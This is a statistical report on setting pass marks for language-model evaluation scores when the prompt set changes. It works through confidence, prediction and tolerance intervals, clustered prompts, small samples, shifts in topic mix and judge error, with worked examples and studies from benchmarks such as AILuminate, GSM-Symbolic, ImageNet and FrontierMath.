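# Setting pass-fail thresholds for evaluation scores when the prompt set changes

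## Scores, prompt sets and pass marks

To evaluate a language model, an evaluator sends it a list of prompts and grades the responses. Developers use the results to decide whether a round of training has made a model safer, whether a filter works or whether a product can ship. A yes-or-no decision needs a pass mark, and one convenient source is an earlier test of the unmodified model. If the prompts change between the two tests, however, the pass mark and the new result are based on different prompts, and the team may learn little of what it wanted to know by comparing them.

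### Terms

Evaluators use different terms for the same things. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model" and calls each task a test item. The network is a group of government bodies that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Other people call the item a sample or an example, and the evaluation a benchmark. In this report, each item is a prompt, and a *prompt set* is the particular collection of prompts on which someone scores a model.

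A *score* is the average result over a prompt set. When each response gets a 1 or a 0, the score is the share of responses that got a 1. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines its score as the percentage of responses that are unsafe. Lower is better for this score, as it is for the misbehaviour rate in the example below.

A *judge* decides which responses count as misbehaviour. The judge may be a person, a mechanical rule or another language model working from a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria. AILuminate uses several models as a jury. Its developers tuned the jury to let few unsafe responses through, accepting that it would also flag many safe ones. A misbehaviour rate therefore depends on the judge, and two judges may produce different rates from the same responses. For this reason, the International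 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the criteria, rubrics and graders constant when comparing outputs.

A *method* is any change whose effect a team is testing, such as a fine-tuning recipe, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) or a filter on the outputs. The *base model* is the model before the team applies that method. If a team puts a new filter on a chatbot that has already had months of safety training, the chatbot without the filter is the base model. Many researchers instead use the term only for a model that has just finished its first phase of training on raw text.

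The *baseline* is the base model's score on a stated prompt set under stated settings. It provides a comparison, because model scores make sense mainly in relation to the scores of other models (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Someone who learns that a model misbehaves on 10% of a prompt set cannot tell whether that is good without knowing how often comparable models misbehave on the same prompts. A *threshold* is the value that a score, or a difference between scores, must reach for a method to pass.

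### Two quantities behind one score

A score of 40% can describe how often a model misbehaves on the prompts in a test, or how often it misbehaves on prompts of that sort. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in February as its report AI 800-3. They call performance on a benchmark's fixed questions *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark *generalized accuracy*. The same distinction applies to a test that counts misbehaviour instead of correct answers.

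That larger population of similar prompts is the *prompt universe*. Usually nobody has a list of it. Miller asks the reader to assume that an evaluator drew the questions at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Without that assumption, an evaluator could not say anything about prompts outside the test.

Suppose a model always misbehaves on eight of twenty prompts and never on the other twelve. Its rate on these prompts is exactly 40%, and further testing on them will not change that. If a method then fixes two of the eight, the rate on these twenty prompts falls by ten percentage points, with no uncertainty. But the evidence for an improvement across the universe of prompts rests on those two. Another draw of twenty might have contained none like them, or two on which the method does harm. The usual 95% interval for the base model's rate in the universe, computed from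 these twenty prompts, runs from roughly 19% to 61%. The method therefore reduced misbehaviour on the list, but it is too early to say whether it does so in the universe.

Real models are less tidy. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats each prompt as having its own probability of producing a given result, so that the same model may pass a prompt on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Miller splits the uncertainty of a score accordingly:

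$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the score as an estimate of the universe's average, $n$ is the number of prompts, $x$ is the model's average result on a prompt, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its results when an evaluator runs prompt $i$ repeatedly. $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the prompts differ from one another, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ reflects the model's inconsistency on any one prompt. For the twenty prompts, the inconsistency is zero, so all the uncertainty about the universe's average comes from $\operatorname{Var}(x)$.

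Asking every prompt several times and averaging the scores shrinks the inconsistency term but doesn't change $\operatorname{Var}(x)$. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the inconsistency term is 1/6. Even unlimited repetition would therefore remove only two thirds of the variance, and the evaluator would need more prompts to reduce the rest.

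NIST's announcement of its report, under the same title, illustrates the gap with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also allow for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to the announcement, the most common method, dividing the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A team that uses this method is in effect estimating generalized accuracy, whether or not it intends to.

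The choice can change a published conclusion. Psychologists and linguists call one version of the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Clark described in 1973. A researcher tests people on a few words or sentences and generalizes to the whole language without accounting for the quirks of those items. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) looks for the same mistake in GSM-Symbolic, a well-known study of mathematical reasoning. The GSM-Symbolic researchers took 100 school-level problems, generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that treats the 100 problems as a sample and lets each have its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.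 The other 12 may still have real but smaller drops, since a sample of 100 problems can easily miss a modest effect, but the result undercuts the claim that the original data had established a drop for every model.

NIST lets evaluators choose between the two quantities and asks them to state which one they chose. A fixed list is the right target when the list itself is the requirement, such as a set of forbidden requests written into a customer's contract. A team developing a method mostly wants to know about the universe of prompts, because it wants the model to behave well beyond the particular prompts in the test.

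### From a baseline to a threshold

The following example, with invented numbers, runs through all the sections. A team has a base model and a prompt set A of 500 prompts. The base model misbehaves on 200 of them, so the baseline is 40%. For results of 0 or 1, Miller gives the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the universe's average that sampling causes, as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{500}} \approx 0.0219$$

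where $p$ is the observed rate. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

$$0.40 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0219 \approx 0.357 \text{ to } 0.443$$

The baseline is 40%, with an interval from 35.7% to 44.3%. If the team drew its prompts independently from the universe, an interval built this way contains the universe's true average in about 95% of repeated samples.

The team now decides that a method passes if its misbehaviour rate falls below 35.7%. Rates between 35.7% and 44.3% look compatible with the base model, so a rate below that range looks like a real change.

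This threshold comes from *an interval around a baseline*. It depends on the base model's rate, the number of prompts and the confidence level, but not on how large an improvement would be worth having. If the team had found the same 40% on 2,000 prompts, the lower edge would have been 37.9%, and methods would have faced an easier mark only because the team had tested the base model on more prompts.

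A team can instead set the threshold as *a required improvement over a baseline*. AILuminate grades a system "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is at most half that of a reference system, which is the second-best scorer among fairly small, openly available systems. Halving the base model's rate on set A would put the threshold at 20%. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a testing framework for AI agents, uses a minimum difference to catch deterioration. A new version of an agent fails if a statistical test shows that its pass rate has dropped below the baseline and the drop is at least as large as a minimum the tester fixed beforehand. It passes if the test shows no drop and the sample was large enough to have detected one. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", which is not a possible result with a bare cut-off at 35.7%. Someone has to choose the minimum difference by deciding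 how large a change matters, because no formula supplies it.

*An absolute requirement* makes no reference to a baseline. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", allows unsafe responses to at most 0.1% of prompts, a standard that its developers set beyond what systems then achieved. A lenient requirement comes from xAI (2025), whose risk management framework of August that year outlined quantitative thresholds for its models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the criterion for deployment as a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The base model in the example would pass at 40% without any modification. xAI seems to have dropped the figure since. The passage on accepting risk in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives no number.

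An absolute requirement can be a sensible condition for release and still be useless for telling whether a method had an effect, because a good enough base model meets it without the method. The team in the example wants to know whether there was an effect, and it has made the answer depend on an endpoint of an interval.

### The move to set B

Teams have good reasons to change their prompts. The old prompts may have appeared in models' training data, or models may have become so good that the prompts no longer separate one from another. AILuminate's developers hold prompts in reserve so that they can rotate them into the official set and watch for systems that do well only on familiar material.

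The team in the example moves to set B, which has 200 prompts, none of them from set A. It applies a method to the base model and tests the modified model on set B with the same judge. The modified model misbehaves on 62 prompts (31%). This is below the 35.7% pass mark, so the team declares the method a success. The result was well within the team's limit, which allowed up to 71 misbehaving responses on 200 prompts.

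The method may well have worked. It is also possible that set B elicits less misbehaviour from this model, and that the base model would have scored 31% there too. The team has not run the base model on set B and has only its confidence interval from set A. Whether that interval can substitute for the missing score depends on what a confidence interval implies about prompts outside the sample used to calculate it.

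## What a confidence interval says about new prompts

The comparison is fairest when both prompt sets come from the same population, as if someone had shuffled 700 prompts and put 500 in set A and 200 in set B. The base model's two scores then estimate the same true average and differ only by chance. Even so, the lower end of the interval from set A is the wrong pass mark for set B, because it doesn't account for the sampling error in set B's score.

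### Confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals

A *confidence interval* gives a range for the average score over the universe of prompts. The one from set A, 35.7% to 44.3%, is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n_{\text{old}}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the old score and $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number of old prompts. Adding more old prompts would narrow this interval toward the average, but scores on sets of 200 prompts would still vary just as much. Even if the team knew that the base model's average was exactly 40%, it should expect 95% of new sets of 200 to give scores between 33.2% and 46.8%.

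A *prediction interval* is a range for the score on a new sample. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a page of documentation for the agency's Dataplot statistics software, gives the formula for the mean of $m$ new observations, based on the mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ of $n$ old ones:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

The multiplier $t$ depends on the confidence level and on $n$, and for 500 prompts it is practically 1.96. For a misbehaviour rate, $s$ is close to $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, so the team's prediction interval is

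$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 0.320 \text{ to } 0.480$$

The $1/500$ term reflects uncertainty about the universe's average, and the $1/200$ term reflects chance in drawing the new set. The confidence interval includes only the first term. The only information about the new set in the formula is its size, so the team could have calculated this range before testing anything on set B.

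The old pass mark allows up to 71 misbehaving responses out of 200, while the lower edge of the prediction interval allows 63. The modified model in the example produced 62 (31%), so it passes either way. If both prompt sets were drawn from the same universe of prompts, an unmodified base model would score 31% or lower only about 1.4% of the time, so the team would have fair evidence of an effect. Passing the old mark isn't enough to show an effect, because a method with 64 to 71 misbehaving responses would also pass, and those scores are within the range expected from an unmodified model.

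The 95% in a prediction interval is a rate over many pairs of samples. Statistics notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute describe an imagined procedure of drawing an old sample, computing the interval, drawing a new observation, and then repeating all three steps. A team that compares one baseline with a succession of new prompt sets draws the old sample only once, so if that draw was unlucky, the error affects every later comparison.

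The range for this situation is a *tolerance interval*, which contains at least a stated share of new results with a stated confidence. It therefore needs two percentages. If the team treats the standard errors as known, an interval that contains at least 95% of new scores, with 95% confidence, is approximately

$$\hat{p} \pm \left(1.96\,\text{SE}_{\text{old}} + 1.645\,\text{SE}_{\text{new}}\right)$$

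The first term allows for the old score missing the universe's average by up to 1.96 standard errors. When the miss is that large, the interval is off-centre, and nearly all the new scores that fall outside it are on the same side. The second multiplier is therefore 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. With standard errors of 2.19 percentage points for the old score and 3.46 for a new one, the interval for sets of 200 prompts runs from 30.0% to 50.0%.

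### How often a new score lands inside the old interval

Write $p$ for the universe's average and $v$ for the variance of a single result, which is $p(1-p)$ when each prompt gets one response. The old score misses $p$ by an amount with variance $v/n_{\text{old}}$, and the new score misses it by an independent amount with variance $v/n_{\text{new}}$. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference between the two scores has variance

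$$v\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

The new score lands inside the old 95% interval when it is within $1.96\sqrt{v/n_{\text{old}}}$ of the old score. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation of the difference cancels $v$ and leaves

$$P(\text{inside}) = P\left(|Z| < \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1 + n_{\text{old}}/n_{\text{new}}}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. When the two sets are the same size, the limit is $1.96/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.386$ and the probability is 83.4%. For 500 old prompts and 200 new ones, the limit is $1.96/\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.048$ and the probability is about 70.5%.

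The other 29.5% splits evenly between the two sides. A method with no effect therefore scores below the old interval, and passes, about 14.7% of the time. Someone who thinks of the lower edge of a 95% interval as a mark that chance beats 2.5% of the time is wrong by a factor of almost six. Other sizes give other rates:

| Old prompts | New prompts | New scores inside the old 95% interval | Methods with no effect that pass |
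|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 44.5% | 27.7% |
| 500 | 200 | 70.5% | 14.7% |
| 500 | 500 | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 4.0% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 44.5% | 27.7% |

The rate of false passes approaches 2.5% only as the new set becomes very large. In the last row, testing the base model on 2,000 prompts makes the pass mark easier to reach. This almost doubles the rate of false passes, because scores on 200 new prompts vary as much as before.

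Some psychologists have known the 83.4% figure for two decades. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) describes an internet study in which Cumming and two colleagues showed researchers a mean with its 95% interval and asked them to mark where the means from ten repetitions might fall. The participants had published in leading journals of psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine. Most appeared to believe that about 5% of the repeated means would fall outside the interval, but the correct average is 16.6%.

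The distribution behind that average is lopsided. Cumming reports calculations with Maillardet in which the median interval contains 89.6% of repeated means, well above the average of 83.4%. Most intervals contain more than 83.4%, but a few are centred far from the true average and contain much less. The 5% of intervals that miss the true average contain fewer than half of the repeated means.

A team with one baseline can't tell which sort it has. If the base model's true average is 40%, as set A suggests, a method with no effect scores below 35.7% on 200 new prompts about 11% of the time. This happens about 35% of the time if set A elicited more misbehaviour than usual and the true average is 37%, and about 2% of the time if the true average is 43%. All three averages lie inside the confidence interval from set A.

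### Reruns and repeated answers

These calculations assume that the standard error of 2.19 points is correct. Evaluators often use one that is too small, which makes their intervals too narrow for any of the purposes above.

One cause is that people habitually judge a score's reliability by rerunning the same test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from which questions were sampled. Together they make up the total noise and correspond, respectively, to the within-prompt and between-prompt parts of the variance. Repeated runs on a fixed prompt set measure only the prediction noise. The model that always misbehaved on the same eight of twenty prompts would get the same score in every run. Wang considers the spread between runs a sufficient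 measure only when the particular questions are all that matters, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public.

Two tests with the same score can differ in how much of their variance comes from rerunning the same questions and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the agency's AI 800-3, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. If precision were judged only by reruns, the table task would therefore look more precisely measured. But if both tasks had the same number of questions and one response per question, the usual standard error would be about the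 same for both, because it depends only on the score and the number of questions.

A related mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same prompt as independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the consequences on LeetCode programming problems. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two styles of instruction and five runs of each, and an automatic judge marked each program as accepted or not. They divided the variance into the same two parts, here written $\sigma_b^2$ between problems and $\mu_w$ within them. The share that lies between problems, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w)$, is the *intraclass correlation*. Treating $R$ runs of each problem as independent understates the variance by a factor of $1 + (R-1)\rho$, known as the *design effect*.

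In this experiment the median $\rho$ was 0.744. On average, the models solved about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none, so the second to fifth answers added little. An interval that treated all 495 answers as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed list of 99. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most.

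Those figures come from one benchmark at one moderately low randomness setting. Repetition would help more on a test with more borderline prompts, where a model misbehaves about half the time. Wang found that when two models answer the same prompts and the analyst looks at the differences, the within-prompt part is typically larger, so repetition helps a good deal.

Suppose the team in the example had asked each prompt in set A five times and treated the 2,500 answers as independent. Its interval would have run from 38.1% to 41.9%, but the correct interval, using the intraclass correlation from the programming problems, would be 36.2% to 43.8%. If the team set its pass mark at 38.1%, a method with no effect would pass about 31% of the time on 200 new prompts, each asked once.

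### Prompts that come in groups

Evaluators often write one scenario and generate many variants of it, or ask several questions about one document. If a model misbehaves on one variant, it will probably misbehave on the others, so ten variants carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. The *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommended to evaluators in 2024, allows for this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups } g}\Big(\sum_{k \in g} d_k\Big)^2}$$

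Here $d_k$ is the result on prompt $k$ minus the overall score. The formula adds these differences within each group before squaring. When the results in a group tend to fall on the same side of the overall score, the differences accumulate and the standard error grows. When they are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the standard error is about the same as the simple one.

Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. These ratios come from Anthropic models of 2024, but they show how much the correction can vary from one test to another.

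*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how often ordinary intervals fail when problems share a source. The data came from a small mathematics model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, the collection in which each school-level problem is a template for many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and checked whether each set's interval contained the score over the whole pool. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary interval had almost the same width in both cases because its formula does not factor in templates. It contained the pool's score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

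Clustered methods need enough groups. Qiu also tried resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, but with ten templates the intervals contained the pool's score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the same approach failed completely when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because a single group cannot show how groups differ. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with the number of problems per source in place of $R$, worked better. On the sets with several problems from each source, this returned coverage to between 93% and 98% when Qiu scored the average success of single attempts. The correction fell short when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

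The intraclass correlation varies widely between tests, from about 0.74 for the mathematics templates to typically 0.034 for the software repositories. Suppose set A has 50 scenarios, set B has 20, each scenario has ten variants, and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 500 prompts in set A provide as much information as about 135 unrelated ones. The prediction interval for set B widens from 32.0%–48.0% to 24.5%–55.5%. The modified model's score of 31%, which was just low enough to count as evidence of an effect, is now well inside the interval.

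### Small sets

The multiplier 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well this works for the small, expensive test sets that have become common. They simulated models with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 80,000 sets of results containing 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

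The problem is worst near 0% and 100%, which matters for rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on none of 50 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. If it misbehaves on one, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. No method could meet a pass mark set at the lower end of that interval, because a misbehaviour rate can't be negative.

For a single model and independent prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval is

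$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For zero out of 50 it runs from 0% to 7.1%. The other option is Bayesian. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after $S$ misbehaving responses to $n$ prompts it takes the middle 95% of a $\text{Beta}(1 + S,\, 1 + n - S)$ distribution. For zero out of 50 this gives about 0.05% to 7.0%.

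For small sets of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups came close to its stated rate. Both the ordinary and the clustered standard errors failed. These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the data came from the distributions those methods assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true rates, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

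For the baseline on set A, the Wilson interval runs from 35.8% to 44.4%, almost the same as before, because the sample of 500 prompts is fairly large and the 40% score is far from both 0% and 100%.

### A different universe

A prediction interval is a sound way to judge a new score if the standard errors are right and the new prompts come from the same population as the old ones. NIST's formula assumes that new observations are independent and identically distributed. Cumming made the same assumption but warned that results probably vary more in practice, because a repeated experiment happens at a different time, perhaps with different people and small differences in procedure.

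Even a change in the mix of topics can break the condition. Qiu drew sets from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics problems, in two ways. When every set had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time. When each set took all its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and level, so the mix changed from set to set, the intervals contained that score 58% of the time.

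Qiu could correct for this because the sets came from one known pool and the variation between its categories was measurable. A team that writes or buys a new prompt set usually has no such pool. Its 500 old results show how much prompts differ within the old universe, but not how far the new universe's average is from the old one. If the base model's average in the universe behind set B is 34%, it will score 31% or lower on 200 prompts from that universe about one time in five, even with no method applied.

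## Why the same model scores differently on different prompts

The *set effect* is the change in a model's score caused by changing only the prompts. Part of it is sampling noise, which a prediction interval allows for. The rest has other causes, and testing more prompts from the population the old set came from would not measure it.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separated these parts when they compared image classifiers on old and new test sets. Write $\hat{p}$ for an observed score and $\mu$ for the average in the universe behind a set. The change from set A to set B is then

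$$\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A = (\mu_A - \hat{p}_A) + (\mu_B - \mu_A) + (\hat{p}_B - \mu_B)$$

The first bracket is how far the old score was from its own universe's average, either because of sampling noise or because developers had tuned the model on the old prompts. The middle bracket is the difference between the two universes' averages, and the last is sampling noise in the new set.

### The mix of topics and difficulty

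Suppose that the team's prompts come in two types. Mild prompts put little pressure on the model to misbehave, and the base model misbehaves on 20% of them. Pressing prompts put a lot of pressure on it, and it misbehaves on 60%. If a share $w$ of the universe is mild, the base model's average is

$$\mu = 0.20\,w + 0.60\,(1 - w)$$

The table gives this average for sets A and B and for a third set, C, which has only pressing prompts. The last column shows the same average with a method applied that reduces misbehaviour on pressing prompts from 60% to 40% and has no effect on mild ones.

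| Prompt set | Mild prompts | Pressing prompts | Base model's average | Average with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The base model is the same in all three rows, but its average score ranges from 30% to 60%. On 200 prompts from set B's universe, the base model with no method applied would pass by scoring below the old mark of 35.7% about 96% of the time. It would also pass the stricter limit from the prediction interval, 63 misbehaving responses, about 70% of the time. The modified model's 31%, which the team took for a success, is one point worse than the base model's average on such prompts.

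The old pass mark is too strict for set C. The method in the last column removes a third of the misbehaviour on pressing prompts, but it still averages 40% on set C and would usually fail. It would usually pass on sets A and B, although it lowers the average by only 10 and 5 points there, compared with 20 on set C.

Compliance rates in real safety tests can vary widely between categories of prompt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. Chu and colleagues sent the unmodified prompts to several models and counted how often the models complied. Overall rates ran from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, but rates in some categories, including adult content and the disclosure of AI use, were as high as 80%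 to 94%. Ten prompts give only a rough estimate for a category, but differences this large mean that changing the balance of categories will probably change the score.

A team may not know which types its prompts fall into. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how the mix of prompts affects scores without replacing any prompts. They took between 1,005 and 1,221 prompts from each of four benchmarks, which covered logical inference, common sense and summarization, and grouped prompts whose scores tended to rise and fall together across models. They then recalculated the models' scores with extra weight on prompts typical of their group, with extra weight on unusual prompts, and with random weights. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and ranks by up to five places among 14 models.

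Those models are now old, and one of the schemes kept only one prompt from each group, which makes a test smaller and noisier. But the models' responses were the same under every scheme. Ailem and colleagues also point out that no weighting is correct for everyone, because each application has its own mix of prompts. The usual practice of weighting every prompt equally also assumes a mix, the one chosen by whoever compiled the list.

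Two sets can also cover the same topics in the same proportions and still differ in difficulty. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They again took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels using the original instructions. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. It had 10,000 photographs, so sampling noise could explain only about one point in either direction.

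The order of the models hardly changed. The most accurate one on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line summarizes the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A pass mark of 78% would have let through at least 21 models on the old photographs and none on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new photographs because those photographs were slightly harder. If years of competition had tuned the models to the old photographs, later models should have kept less of their advantage on the new ones, since their developers had had more chances to tune them. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with slightly more than a point on the new set. When the researchers built a test from only the easiest photographs in their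 pool of candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. Small decisions about which candidates to keep were enough to change every model's score.

In the same experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the best model's score fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older technique's fell 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. The effect of the test set can therefore differ between models, and subtracting a constant from every score would not have corrected for it.

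These were image classifiers, and the drops may not be the same size for language models. But the people who rebuilt the test had detailed documentation of the original procedure and were trying to match it. A team that writes set B from memory of how it wrote set A has less reason to expect the two sets to be equally difficult.

### Wording, format and the judge

A model may respond differently when the same request is reworded. In GSM-Symbolic, changing only the names and numbers in questions shifted some models' scores. A new misbehaviour prompt may change much more than that, for instance by presenting the situation as hypothetical, using a ruder tone or asking for the answer in a fixed format. The same change may raise one model's misbehaviour rate and lower another's. To separate the effect of wording from a model's ordinary inconsistency, an evaluator can compare the change after rewording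 with the change between repeated runs of the original prompt.

New wording can also move a score by affecting the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score when a judge makes mistakes:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{score}) = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true rate of misbehaviour. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving responses that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both misbehave half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the models' expected scores are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

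The same can happen to one model on two prompt sets. Suppose the base model's true rate is 40% on both sets and the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses on both. The judge catches 90% of the misbehaviour on set A but only 80% on set B, where the prompts draw longer, less direct responses. The expected score is 39% on set A and 35% on set B, so the base model would tend to pass on set B because the judge misses more misbehaviour there.

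*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect across languages. Eight automatic judges scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were language models that rated responses from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which are used in training and score on a continuous scale. All eight gave significantly different average scores to different languages. They tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. Hindi and Hebrew came out near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom. On the five-point scale, the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point.

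These shifts led to large differences in pass rates when one cut-off was used for all languages. A reward model called Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of English responses to safety prompts and 67% of Ukrainian ones. Yet it ranked the better of two responses higher 93% of the time in English and 87% of the time in Ukrainian. An evaluator who checked only its rankings would have had little warning that the cut-off set different standards in the two languages. If a team adds translated prompts, the measured misbehaviour rate may change even when the model's answers have the same content.

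### Faulty prompts

Some prompts contain mistakes, or come with a wrong answer or a bad test for marking the response, and correcting these errors changes scores. For example, the research organization Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of an original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the ranking of models stayed similar, but scores rose "across the board".

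By a rough calculation, the new version of the benchmark could almost double one model's score on Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version of Tier 4. That is 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch had not made public. The new version corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 19 of these and would solve the 12 corrected ones, its score would rise to 30 of the 41 remaining problems, or 73%.

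The real effect was probably smaller, since a corrected problem can still be too hard. But the possibility makes scores from before and after the correction hard to compare. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the newer GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. The 38% and 75% scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the corrections.

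An earlier grading correction raised some models' scores without any new answers. In January 2026, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch discovered that its automatic grader had been marking one Tier 4 problem incorrectly. It re-graded the answers it had already collected and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. Each of these models gained about two percentage points, the value of one problem.

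Programming tests have similar faults. A model passes one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified if its code passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention, such as a function's name, and so rejected code that worked.

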